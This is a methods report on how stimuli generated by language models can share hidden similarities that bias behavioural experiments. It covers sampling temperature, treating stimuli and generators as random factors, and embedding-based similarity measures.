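# Hidden homogeneity when language models generate stimuli for behavioural research

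## What stimuli do in an experiment, and what changes when a model writes them

Researchers who study behaviour increasingly use language models to write the scenarios and questions they show to participants, and image generators to make the pictures. Suppose a psychologist who wants to know how people judge rule-breaking at work asks a model for 40 workplace dilemmas. Each one reads well and describes a plausible conflict, and a colleague who checks a handful finds nothing to correct. But someone who compares all 40 would see that most take place in a mid-sized office, nearly all have the same gentle, earnest tone, and the right course is almost always to talk openly with a manager. The study would therefore mostly cover frank conversations in offices rather than work in general.

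The case is invented, but it has a close real parallel. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries. The Norwegian stories had fjords and the Palestinian ones olive trees, but the great majority shared a plot in which someone lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor conflict by reviving a tradition. The researchers observe that each story seems to be about a specific person in a specific situation until one reads many together. They studied one small and now dated model with one bare prompt, so the plot itself may not recur with other models or prompts. This report calls the broader pattern "hidden homogeneity", which is not an established technical term, and uses it to mean similarity across a set of stimuli that inspecting the items one at a time does not reveal.

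### Stimuli, conditions and the population behind them

A stimulus is anything a researcher shows participants to elicit a response, such as a text, a picture or a question. A vignette is a short written scenario that participants read and respond to, and a survey item is a single question or statement in a questionnaire. In an experiment, the researcher deliberately changes one feature of the stimulus and holds the rest as constant as possible. This change is the manipulation, and the resulting versions are the conditions. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to write moral dilemmas in which an action harms someone. In some conditions the harm was a necessary means to the good outcome, and in others it was a side effect. Participants rated the action as less permissible, and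 the harm as more intended, when the harm was a means.

The claim in such a study concerns harm as a means in general, so the 50 scenarios that Fränken and colleagues built stand in for a far larger number that nobody will ever write. The stimulus population is all the stimuli to which a researcher wants the result to apply, and the items in the study are a sample from it, much as the participants are a sample of people. Sameness among the items is a fault only when they share a feature that varies in the population and could affect the response, so a study of office etiquette can reasonably set all its items in offices.

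A small sample is also risky because every item brings in features that the researcher did not choose. The methods blog Data Colada discusses an experiment that compared intentional and unintentional versions of various acts. The largest effect came from an item in which John cuts himself, either on purpose, to deal with emotional pain, or by accident while chopping vegetables. The bloggers suspect that readers of the first version wanted to help John, which has little to do with blame. Such a feature is a confound, because it differs between the conditions along with the intended manipulation and also affects the response. The bloggers admit that this is speculation, but if the study had used only that item, nobody would have had a reason to suspect a confound.

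Psychologists have long known about this problem but have tended to overlook it. In *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, Wells and Windschitl (1999) studied 106 undergraduates, 72 graduate students and 48 members of psychology faculties, and found all three groups insensitive to the need for a sample of stimuli unless the problem was rather obvious. They also stress that using too few stimuli can limit how far a result generalises, and may even mean that the study fails to test the concept it claims to test. More recently, *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* described the choice of stimuli in psychology as typically unsystematic and undocumented, which lets in confounds that are then hidden by averaging over the items.

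The problem existed before language models, but using them changes the generator. A generator is the source of a stimulus, either a human author or a particular model with its prompt and settings. When researchers wrote their own vignettes, one laboratory's peculiarities had at least some chance of differing from another's. If many laboratories use the same model, their vignettes may share its peculiarities, and a replication with freshly generated vignettes can reproduce the flaw it should expose.

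### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes how the program then adds that token to the input and repeats the process until it draws a special token that marks the end.

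A setting called temperature controls how often the draw lands on a less probable token. The model first gives each candidate a score, $z_i$. At temperature $T$, in the formula that Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, set out, the candidate's probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

Changing the temperature $T$ changes the probabilities of the candidate tokens but not their order. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. As $T$ grows, the probabilities become more equal. Suppose a dilemma begins "The dispute started in the", and at temperature 1 the model gives "office" a probability of 0.6, "hospital" 0.3 and "warehouse" 0.1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and raising it to 2 changes them to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19.

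This little calculation explains a good deal of the opening case. Forty separate requests at temperature 1 would put about 24 of the dilemmas in an office, and doubling the temperature would still put about 19 there. There is nothing wrong with any single draw, since "office" is a perfectly good word. The sameness lies in the distribution from which all 40 draws come, and one draw reveals almost nothing about a distribution. (If the researcher instead asks for all 40 in one request, the earlier dilemmas become part of the text that conditions the later ones, and the draws are no longer separate.)

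A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing, which produces a base model. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and match human preferences. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (Lin, 2025) summarises a common method, in which people rate the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the language model is trained further to produce text that would score well. Almost every model that researchers use through a chat window has had post-training, which is one suspected source of narrow output.

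### Putting a number on likeness

Forty vignettes make 780 pairs, more than most people will compare carefully. Researchers therefore often use a separate model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of typically several hundred numbers. Texts with similar content get similar lists. Each list can be pictured as an arrow, or vector, in a space with one dimension for each number, so responses with similar meanings become "vectors pointing in similar directions" (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026, *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*).

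Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two embeddings match. For embeddings $a$ and $b$, it is $a \cdot b / (\|a\|\,\|b\|)$, the cosine of the angle between them. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Some papers report cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity. Both measures need a baseline for comparison, because two texts written to the same instructions will look fairly alike whatever they say. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt.

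### Three things that "homogeneity" can mean

In its plainest sense, homogeneity means that the items repeat each other. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, call this intra-model repetition when the items come from one model. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models and found a lighthouse in 51.2% of them and a character called Elias in 26.5%. These percentages will not apply to a set of vignettes, because the prompts were as minimal as "Write a story" and a researcher's instructions would normally rule out lighthouses. Items can also repeat each other in structure. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026) separates a story's template from the words that fill it, and two vignettes can share a template even if they have almost no nouns in common.

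Homogeneity can also mean that the whole set departs in one direction from what people would have written. The comparison is with a human reference set, meaning stimuli that several people wrote to the same instructions. Hamilton and Mimno had no such set, but they compared their stories with 2,700 contemporary novels, in which "Elias" was about 900 times rarer. A set can depart this way without much repetition. *DailyDilemmas* (2024) started from more than 50,000 moral dilemmas that GPT-4 wrote and drew 80 from each of 17 topics, which guarantees varied subject matter. The mix of human values in the dilemmas still revealed a bias in GPT-4. A set can also be repetitive without departing from what people write. If most people who write a workplace dilemma set it in an office, a model that does the same is repetitive but typical of human authors.

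The last meaning is that different models produce similar items, which Jiang and colleagues call inter-model homogeneity. Nearly all of the recurrent words in Hamilton and Mimno's stories came from all four models, each from a different developer. This is the meaning that matters to a researcher who uses several models to make a stimulus set more varied. If the models produce similar items, adding a second one increases variety less than the researcher might expect.

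Reading items one at a time, however carefully, reveals none of the three, because each depends on how an item compares with the other items, the texts that people would have written, or another model's output. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. The models' individual answers scored at least as original as the people's, but they resembled each other far more than the people's answers did. The tests ask for word lists and uses for a hammer, which are quite different from vignettes, but work on stories points in the same direction. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal and Hatzel (2026) compared stories that people and ten models wrote to the same prompts. They asked whether a human story's narrative was closer to that of another person's story or a model's. An automatic method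 that agreed with human annotators 82% of the time picked the other person's story in only 30.8% of cases. They interpret this as a sign that the leading models produce something near an average human story. That would explain why a reviewer who compares a single item with their idea of human writing accepts it.

### Models that write the materials and models that stand in for participants

In a behavioural study, a language model can write what participants see or answer in the participants' place. The second use has its own known weakness, which is that the answers can vary very little. In six of the 14 psychology studies that Park and colleagues ran on GPT-3.5, an older model, about a thousand runs gave virtually the same answer to a central question.

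When language models simulate participants, uniform output corrupts the data directly. When they generate stimuli, the data are still a sound record of what real people did, but it is uncertain which research question those people's responses answer. Journals have also begun to treat the two uses differently. In APS Observer's *How Should Psychologists Use AI and Big Data?*, Kong Meng Liew, an associate editor of a methods journal, presents generating text stimuli as a way to streamline the writing, but calls the replacement of human participants "a concerning trend".

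### Why researchers use generated stimuli

The most obvious reason to have a model write stimuli is that it saves labour. A situational judgment test, for example, describes a situation and asks which response the participant would choose. *Automatic Item Generation for Personality Situational Judgment Tests with Large Language Models* (2024) describes how experts write one by identifying critical incidents, drafting the scenarios and devising plausible response options. A model shortens all of these steps. Lechuga and Karle (2026), in *Generating Experimental Text Stimuli for Psychological Research Using ChatGPT*, also recommend using a model to write vignettes because it saves time and mental effort. Hamilton and Mimno paid $180 for their 20,000 stories, less than a cent each. At that price, a study that once used four vignettes can use four hundred.

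The more scientific reason to use a model is control. Fränken and colleagues diagrammed the causes and effects in a dilemma and had the model turn the diagram into a template, so that they could change one causal feature and keep the rest of the story the same. Researchers at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poland did something similar with pictures, producing versions of the same emotional scenes with children, adults or older people in them. This kind of control makes items alike on purpose, but it is hard to do that without also making them alike in ways the researchers didn't plan.

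Generated stimuli also allow designs that were hardly practical before. *Recalibrating the Compass* (Peng and Yang, 2025) reviews experiments in which a model tailored persuasive messages to each participant's personality or politics, or held a live conversation about the participant's own beliefs. In such a study, every participant may receive a text that no researcher has read, in which case researchers have not even checked the stimuli item by item.

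## Deciding what the stimuli stand for and how many generators to use

A researcher who asks a model for 40 workplace dilemmas usually knows what participants will do with them, but may not have decided what population they sample. The stimulus population could be disputes between colleagues in any paid job, disputes in American offices, or just those 40 texts. Data that support a claim about one of these populations can be nearly useless for a claim about another. So the researcher should write down the population before generating anything, in enough detail that a stranger could judge whether a given dilemma belongs to it.

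*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes the usual aim as generalising to new people who meet new stimuli of the same type. This aim affects how many stimuli a study needs and, when a model writes them, how many generators it needs.

### Why more participants cannot make up for too few stimuli

In 1973 the psycholinguist Herbert Clark criticised his colleagues for analysing experiments on language as if the words they tested were the only ones in the language. Suppose 50 people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and the researcher works out the margin of error from the differences among the 50 people alone. This analysis treats the 40 words as fixed. Wolsiefer and co-authors, writing about tests of implicit attitudes, point out that a result obtained this way extends to new participants only if they see exactly the same stimuli. In simulations reported in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect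 fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson found that tests that allowed for variation among only people or only items produced, in extreme cases, at least ten times as many false positives as intended. For a test meant to have a 5% false-positive rate, that means a rate of 50% or more.

Wells and Windschitl describe conflicting findings on how credible mock jurors find child witnesses. Some studies found that jurors believed children less than adults, some found no difference, and others found that jurors believed children of six to eight more. Each study had used one child and one adult, or occasionally two, to deliver the same scripted testimony. Wells and two other colleagues then used 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults as witnesses. Credibility varied far more among witnesses of the same age than between age groups, and a random eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming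 more credible than a random adult. The earlier studies had in effect compared one particular child with one particular adult, so Wells and Windschitl put the functional sample size of such an experiment at one, however many people take part.

The statistical remedy is to treat stimuli as a random factor, meaning as a sample from a larger population, just as researchers already treat participants. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), Judd, Westfall and Kenny showed how to do this with mixed models, which estimate several sources of random variation at once. They also showed that failing to treat either participants or stimuli as random substantially biases the analysis.

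Once stimuli count as a sample, a study can have too few of them. If participants are the only random factor, adding more will eventually detect any real effect, but if stimuli are also a random factor and their number is fixed, it often won't. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give formulas for statistical power, the probability that a study detects an effect that exists. For a medium-sized effect in a study that uses different stimuli in each condition, where stimuli account for 30% of the variance in responses, the maximum power is about 20% with eight stimuli in all and about 70% with 32, even with unlimited participants. Studies often use too few stimuli for their number of participants. In one research area that they mention, the average study had 80 participants and only 12 stimuli.

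Repeating a study with new participants does not help either if the stimuli stay the same. The same three psychologists argued in *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* (2015) that a replication should also use new stimuli, and often more of them. Their example is the risky shift, the supposed tendency of groups to make riskier decisions than individuals. Almost all the research on it relied on a single sample of stimuli, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative.

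Researchers also have an awkward incentive to use similar stimuli, because, as Judd and colleagues note, making stimuli more alike increases power. Researchers who study face perception, for instance, often edit out facial hair and other oddities, knowing that they then can't generalise to unedited faces. A model that sets every dilemma in the same kind of office has the same two effects without anyone having chosen them. Hidden homogeneity can therefore make a significant result more likely while narrowing the range of situations to which it applies.

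### Adding the generator as a level

Participants and stimuli are the two random factors in most of this work. Generated stimuli add a third, because the model, prompt and settings that a researcher used are one generator out of many that would have done the job. Suppose $G$ generators each write $m$ stimuli, and every stimulus comes in two versions, one for each condition. If the generators are independent of each other, the variance of the average effect is

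$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{G} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{Gm} + \sigma_E^2$$

In the first term, $\sigma_G^2$ is the between-generator variance, or how much the effect would differ from one generator to another if each wrote an unlimited number of stimuli. In the second, $\sigma_S^2$ is how much the effect differs among stimuli from the same generator. The last term is the error from participants and noise.

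Differences between generators matter here only when they change the effect. A model that writes gloomy dilemmas in both conditions may lower every rating without changing the difference between the conditions. This holds only if every generator writes for every condition. If one model wrote all the dilemmas in which harm is a means and another wrote all those in which it is a side effect, any difference between the two models would look like an effect of the manipulation.

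In an invented example, $\sigma_G$ is 0.15, $\sigma_S$ is 0.20 and $\sigma_E$ is 0.04, in the standard-deviation units that psychologists use for effect sizes. With one generator and 40 stimuli, the variance is 0.0225 + 0.0010 + 0.0016 = 0.0251, so the standard error is about 0.158. An analysis that ignores generators leaves out the first term and gives a standard error of about 0.051. Its 95% confidence interval will contain the true average effect only about 47% of the time, and if the true effect is zero, the study will find a significant effect about 53% of the time.

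Nearly all the error comes from the term that the analysis leaves out, and generating more stimuli does not shrink that term. Increasing the number of stimuli from 40 to 400 with the same generator lowers the true standard error only from 0.158 to 0.156. The analysis now estimates the standard error as 0.041, so its interval contains the true effect only about 40% of the time.

Spreading the same 40 stimuli over more generators helps much more. The last column of the table shows the number of independent stimuli, each from a different generator, that would give an equally precise estimate of the effect.

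| Generators | Stimuli from each | True standard error | Worth in independent stimuli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.158 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.118 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.091 | 9.4 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.074 | 16 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.056 | 40 |

With a single generator, the last figure would not rise above 2.8, however many stimuli were used. This matches Judd and colleagues' rule of thumb that, whenever one random factor is nested inside another, adding units at the higher level usually helps more than adding units at the lower one.

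The same limit applies when every participant gets different stimuli. Judd and colleagues show that this design always has more power than giving everyone the same set, but warn that it may need an impractical number of items. For example, 30 participants who each respond 15 times would need 450 items. A language model makes it practical to produce that many, but if they all come from the same generator, the first term of the formula does not shrink.

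In this example, adding generators helps less after about eight, when the generator term (0.0028) is roughly as large as the rest of the variance (0.0026). Eight is also much better than four because the researcher has to estimate $\sigma_G$ from the data. Suppose different participants judge each generator's stimuli, and the researcher treats each generator's average effect as one observation. A 95% interval then extends about 3.2 standard errors either side of the estimate with four generators (roughly ±0.29) and 2.4 with eight (roughly ±0.17). With two generators, it extends 12.7 standard errors either side. Two generators can reveal that an effect depends on who or what wrote the stimuli, but they are too few to give a good estimate of how much it varies.

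All of this depends on the value of $\sigma_G$. If it were 0.05 rather than 0.15, the interval from a single generator would contain the true effect about 84% of the time, which is a fairly modest flaw.

### Why one generator's data cannot reveal the problem

A researcher with one generator cannot tell from the data whether $\sigma_G$ is large. The effect for each stimulus is the sum of the true average effect, the generator's departure from that average, the stimulus's own departure, and noise. The first two are the same for all 40 stimuli. If the true average is 0.30 and the generator adds 0.15, the data will look exactly as they would if the true average were 0.45 and the generator added nothing. Comparing one half of the set with the other, or dropping items one at a time, cannot separate the true average from the generator's departure, because every subset includes the same 0.15.

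Experiments often fail to separate two sources of variation, usually with less harm than when a single generator is used. Judd and colleagues explain that when each participant responds only once in each condition, the analysis can't distinguish real differences in how people react to the manipulation from ordinary noise. Both end up in the error term, so the test is still fair. With a single generator, the variation that the analysis can't separate ends up in the estimated effect, and the error term is too small.

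### Random effects and hand-picked stimuli

In *The generalizability crisis*, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni extended the argument about stimuli to tasks and research sites. Researchers clearly intend their claims to cover other tasks and sites, but few model these as random effects, so their verbal conclusions go well beyond what their statistics support. A published reply objected that random effects would not fix this, because a random-effects model treats the stimuli as random draws from a population, whereas researchers pick them by hand.

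Much of this is right. The standard error from such a model describes the uncertainty about further stimuli that the same selection process would produce. If that process never produces a dispute in a warehouse, the standard error cannot reflect how people judge such disputes. Picking items because they seem typical does not help either. Wells and Windschitl imagine someone comparing the Rolling Stones with Beethoven to find out whether rock or classical music interferes more with learning. Both seem like obvious choices, but each may be closer to the ideal of its category than to the average.

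Still, the objection is a poor reason to leave the term out, because leaving it out means assuming that the effect does not vary between stimuli at all. Researchers seldom sample participants at random either, but hardly anyone concludes that they should ignore differences between people.

The objection applies differently to stimuli written by language models. If a researcher sends the same prompt 40 times and keeps every answer, the stimuli are random draws, unlike most sets that psychologists have written. This satisfies the statistical assumption, but the draws come from the model's distribution, which is the wrong population. The generators themselves are not a random sample, because a few developers produce the leading models, researchers choose among those for price and convenience, and nobody has a list of all possible generators to sample from.

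When researchers can name a feature that matters, such as the kind of workplace, it is sensible to fix the proportion of each kind in advance and compare the effect between kinds, without treating the feature as random. Random effects can then cover the variation that nobody thought to name. The resulting standard error is probably best read as a minimum.

### One researcher is also one generator

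A psychologist who writes all 40 dilemmas alone is a single generator, and the formula applies unchanged. The best evidence that it matters who writes the stimuli is *Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests* (Landy, Jia and colleagues, 2020). Fifteen research teams took part, and up to 13 of them independently created materials to test each of five hypotheses, on topics such as moral judgement and negotiation. The organisers randomly assigned more than 15,000 participants to the different versions. For four of the five hypotheses, materials from different teams produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions.

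Even the narrowest range of estimates ran from −0.37 to 0.26. With about a dozen teams, a range that wide implies a standard deviation of nearly 0.2. Some of that variation is sampling error, but the figure suggests that 0.15 was not too high for the worked example. But these teams designed whole studies, and authors who fill in the same template would presumably differ less. Landy and colleagues also found that the teams' skill explained almost none of the variation, so finding a more skilled author would not have solved the problem.

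The pattern seems fairly general. In *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, Holzmeister and colleagues compared 70 replication projects that each ran in many laboratories with 11 projects that each tested one hypothesis with several designs. Effects varied relatively little between participant populations, but they varied between designs at least as much as sampling error alone would predict. Eleven projects is a small number, and the researchers advise caution.

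A reviewer who objects to 40 vignettes from one model should also object to 40 vignettes from one professor. The professor may even be worse in one respect, because the professor's hypothesis can influence the vignettes, while it is at least possible to keep a hypothesis out of a model's prompt. Landy and colleagues mention that researchers who think moral judgement is intuitive tend to use simple, emotional scenarios, while those who think it rests on reasoning use complicated ones that set values against each other.

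Using a model becomes worse than using human authors when results from many studies are combined. If ten laboratories each run the example study with their own author, the generator term shrinks to a tenth and the combined standard error is about 0.05. If all ten use the same model with much the same prompt, the combined standard error stays at about 0.15. Human authors have this advantage only because there are many of them, and ten laboratories that copied one professor's vignettes would do no better than ten that used the same model.

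### When one generator is enough

One generator is enough when its output is the thing under study. If the question is how people react to advice from a particular chatbot, text from any other model is irrelevant. A claim about AI-written advice in general needs several models. A persuasion experiment of the kind Peng and Yang review could support either claim, so the researchers have to say which one they mean.

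One generator is also enough when the claim is only about the items themselves. A group developing a questionnaire that everyone will use word for word needs to know how people answer those particular questions, so it is correct to treat the questions as fixed. One generator is also enough to show that an effect can occur, provided nobody then claims to know how large or common it is. The title and abstract usually determine how broad the claim is. A paper whose title refers to moral judgement makes a claim about moral judgement in general, even if its methods section names the one model that wrote the dilemmas.

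### When the models share a bias

So far the formula has assumed that each generator departs from the true average independently of the others. Models from different developers may well not, because they learn from overlapping text and go through similar post-training, and there is direct evidence that their outputs converge. In that case each model's departure has a part that is common to all the models, with variance $\sigma_C^2$, and a part of its own, with variance $\sigma_U^2$:

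$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d) = \sigma_C^2 + \frac{\sigma_U^2}{G} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{Gm} + \sigma_E^2$$

The first term is not divided by anything, so adding models cannot reduce it. If half of the between-generator variance in the worked example is shared by all models, the true standard error with eight models and five stimuli each is 0.124 instead of 0.074. Even with unlimited models, stimuli and participants, it would still be 0.106.

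Comparing the models with each other reveals only how they differ, so the data again can't show what they share. An analysis that measured the differences perfectly would give a standard error of about 0.063, and its 95% interval would contain the true effect about 68% of the time. That is better than 47%, but a researcher who had followed the earlier formula would have no reason to suspect a problem. Using several prompts with one model makes the problem worse. Each prompt creates a new generator by this report's definition, but all of them inherit the model's habits, and usually those of the one person who wrote the prompts.

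Krefeld-Schwalb and Hua, in *Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations*, respond to the finding that populations matter little by arguing that any such judgement depends on the sampling frame, the range of populations that the studies drew on. The same criticism would apply to someone who tries four similar models, sees the effect hardly change and concludes that the generator is unimportant.

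To detect a bias that the models share, a researcher needs some generators that are unlikely to have it, and human authors are the obvious candidates. Replacing two of the eight models with people would leave the bias in the other six, but it would allow a comparison between human-written and model-written stimuli, though a rough one with only two authors. If the effects differ between the two sets, the researcher should report both, because an average would depend mainly on how many people and models happened to be included. Two colleagues from the same laboratory may also share a bias, and for dilemmas about work in general it would be better to ask people who have worked in a warehouse or a hospital.

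## Measuring how alike the stimuli are

A researcher who has 40 dilemmas from a model can measure how alike they are before any participant reads one. Texts can be alike in their wording, in their construction or in what happens in them, and a measure of one kind of likeness may reveal little about the others. Any measure also needs a baseline, ideally a human reference set. Few published studies have one, which is why the best-known claims about how alike models' outputs are have proved hard to interpret. (Questionnaires have redundancy measures of their own, which belong with survey items.)

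### Repeated words and phrases

The quickest check is to list every run of four or more words that occurs in more than one item, along with the most frequent names, job titles and places. The list needs little interpretation, because anyone can see from it if 17 of the 40 dilemmas have a manager called Sarah. Models from different developers sometimes share whole phrases too. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a short description of a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models also wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success.

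Researchers who score similarity often use metrics from work on translation and summarising. BLEU is roughly the proportion of short word sequences in one text that also occur in another. ROUGE-L depends on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

Neither score detects a paraphrase. One dilemma might begin "A nurse discovers that a colleague has falsified a chart" and another "On the night shift, Amina notices someone altering drug records". They pose much the same problem but have no words in common. This matters most to researchers who use several models to make a set of stimuli more varied. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 18 models to 279 open-ended questions and concluded that models say similar things in different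 words. A count of shared phrases would therefore make a set from several models look more varied than it is.

### Shared sentence patterns

Forty dilemmas can follow the same pattern even if they share no phrases. Each might open with a name, an age and a job, go on to a discovery, and end with the question of whether to speak up. Software that tags each word with its part of speech can find such patterns, since "Maria, a 34-year-old accountant" and "Tom, a 51-year-old welder" have the same sequence of tags. An easier method is to copy the opening sentences of all the items into one column and the closing sentences into another, then read down each column.

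Openings and closings deserve this attention because models have strong habits there. Qiu and colleagues compared how answers open and found an average difference of 0.07 between two answers from the same model and 0.32 between answers from different models. The result for closings was similar. Both were among the features on which each model was most consistent and most distinct from the other models.

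A high score is not a concern for items that a researcher deliberately built from one template, because they should share their construction. Varied construction also does not guarantee varied content, since a researcher could rewrite the opening sentences of all 40 dilemmas without changing any of the plots.

### Average similarity between embeddings

Embeddings are the usual way to get past wording. With $n$ items whose embeddings are $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the average similarity over all pairs is

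$$\bar c = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(x_i, x_j)$$

The most cited use of this average is in Jiang and colleagues' work. They took 100 open-ended prompts from real chatbot conversations and drew 50 responses to each prompt from each of 25 models, at temperature 1. For every combination of model and prompt, they averaged the similarity over the 1,225 pairs of responses. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of these combinations. Average similarities between the responses of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Responses paired at random from the whole collection had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2.

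A similarity of 0.8 between answers to the same prompt looks like near-total repetition when compared with 0.1 or 0.2 for random pairs. Schaeffer and colleagues object that almost any competent writer would look as repetitive on this comparison. A random pair might be a blurb for an invented religion and an account of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Two answers to one prompt share a topic, some vocabulary and a rough length, even when their ideas differ.

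Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured how similar two answers to the same prompt are when their ideas differ, as when one metaphor compares time to a river and another compares it to a thief. They took the responses that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models and sorted them by idea in two ways. For 15 prompts, a language model read each response and named its main idea. For 50 prompts, an algorithm grouped the responses by their embeddings. The median similarity between answers with different ideas was 0.70 with the first method and 0.72 with the second, and 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Much of what looked like repetition was similarity that came from answering the same prompt.

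In Jiang and colleagues' results, same-prompt pairs exceeded a similarity of 0.8 roughly two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this comparison. Their different-idea pairs also came from models, so a style that all models share would raise the 0.70 as well, and only human answers to the same prompts could show by how much. Jiang and colleagues have since revised their text to describe the random pairs as a reference for the scale and "not a matched baseline for same-prompt convergence". The 79% still stands as a measurement, but nobody knows what the figure would be for people.

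A researcher with 40 dilemmas should not adopt 0.8, or any other number, as a general limit on similarity, because the typical similarity between different ideas depends on the prompt. It ranged from 0.33 to 0.81 across the 15 prompts with labelled ideas. Instructions for a vignette usually specify far more than a chatbot user's prompt does, which would presumably raise the similarity further. Similarity also depends on the embedding model. Schaeffer and colleagues found that one collection of metaphors averaged 0.805 with one embedding model and 0.831 with another.

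The average also doesn't show how similarity is distributed within the set. Forty dilemmas that all have a similarity of 0.80 to each other have the same average as a set of 32 near-copies with a similarity of 0.90 to each other and eight dilemmas with a similarity of about 0.63 to every other dilemma. A researcher would want to rethink the whole prompt for the first set, but replace the near-copies in the second.

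### What embeddings register and what they leave out

Embeddings also may not measure what readers would call similarity. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, a pair of answers that shared an idea had a higher cosine similarity than a pair that didn't in about 73% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Qiu and colleagues compared embedding similarity with human ratings. Eight annotators rated 90 pairs of chatbot answers for similarity of meaning and, separately, of form, with three ratings per pair. The similarity between embeddings of whole answers had a correlation of only 0.42 with the ratings of meaning and 0.14 with the ratings of form, and the researchers could not distinguish the latter from zero. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but the annotators rated its overall similarity two out of five.

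Splitting the answers into sentences and matching the sentences with the same embedding model raised the correlation with meaning to 0.61. BLEU, which only counts shared word sequences, reached 0.54. With 90 pairs, the order of these three figures could be partly luck, but they are no evidence that embeddings of whole texts are better than cruder methods. The result for form may matter less for vignettes, because annotators' ratings of form depended mostly on features such as bulleted lists and length, which seldom differ much between vignettes in one study.

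The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Patel and colleagues asked 68 models, released between March 2023 and July 2026, for unusual uses of everyday objects. The average cosine distance between models from different developers fell from about 0.50 among the earliest releases to below 0.40 among the latest, but on prompts from real users it fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Qiu and colleagues followed five families of open-weight models from 2024 to 2026. The distance between models fell by 10% when they compared embeddings of whole answers, but rose by 9.6% when they matched sentences instead. It is therefore unclear whether models are becoming more alike.

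The evidence about single models is more consistent. Over the same period, the distance between answers from the same model shrank significantly on 17 of Qiu and colleagues' 25 measures and grew significantly on five. The models were fairly small, so the trend may not hold for the largest ones. Still, a researcher who plans to use one model has no reason to assume that a newer release will produce more varied stimuli.

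### When several generators contribute

If the items come from several generators, the researcher will want to know how much of the variety comes from having more than one. A measure called Rao's quadratic entropy can answer this when every generator contributes the same number of items. It is the average cosine distance over all pairs, counting each item's zero distance from itself, and for embeddings of length 1 it divides exactly:

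$$Q_{\text{total}} = Q_{\text{within}} + Q_{\text{between}}$$

Here $Q_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between items from the same generator, and $Q_{\text{between}}$ is the mean squared distance between the generators' average embeddings and the overall average.

Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for 50 metaphors each on 12 topics. For metaphors about time, $Q_{\text{total}}$ was 0.301 and $Q_{\text{within}}$ was 0.144, which leaves 0.157, or 52% of the total, for differences between the models. On the other topics, this share was between 36% and 51%. Adding models widened the range of ideas less than these percentages suggest, since 80.5% of the metaphors about time, from all 15 models together, included a river. Much of the difference between models must therefore lie in phrasing, length and layout, which embeddings mix with content.

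Qiu and colleagues report another way to compare generators, which needs similar care. Their score is

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{between}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{within}}}$$

where each $D$ is an average distance. A score of 1 means that answers from different models are no further apart than answers from one model. For embeddings of whole answers, $N$ is 0.905, which suggests that it hardly matters which model a researcher uses. The distances behind it are 0.101 within models and 0.176 between them, so answers from different models are about 74% further apart. The score is high mainly because $D_{\text{random}}$, which includes answers to unrelated prompts, is 0.895. Qiu and colleagues themselves treat $N$ as a way to rank measures and publish the distances alongside it, and a researcher who uses the score should do the same.

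### Clusters

A clustering algorithm sorts embeddings into groups, but the number of groups depends heavily on the algorithm, so it is not a reliable count of how many kinds of dilemma there are. Schaeffer and colleagues applied three clustering algorithms to the 750 metaphors on each topic. One found between 22 and 41 groups per topic, another between 6 and 17, and the third between 4 and 23. Changing the settings of a single algorithm moved its median from more than 32 groups to fewer than four. The count would probably be even less stable with 40 items instead of 750.

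A two-dimensional plot of embeddings can also mislead, because it discards most of the differences between texts. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own metaphors, two dimensions captured between 25% and 41% of the variance, depending on the topic. Jiang and colleagues originally wrote that metaphors about time formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver", after seeing two clumps in such a plot. Their revised caption refers only to two "visually prominent regions".

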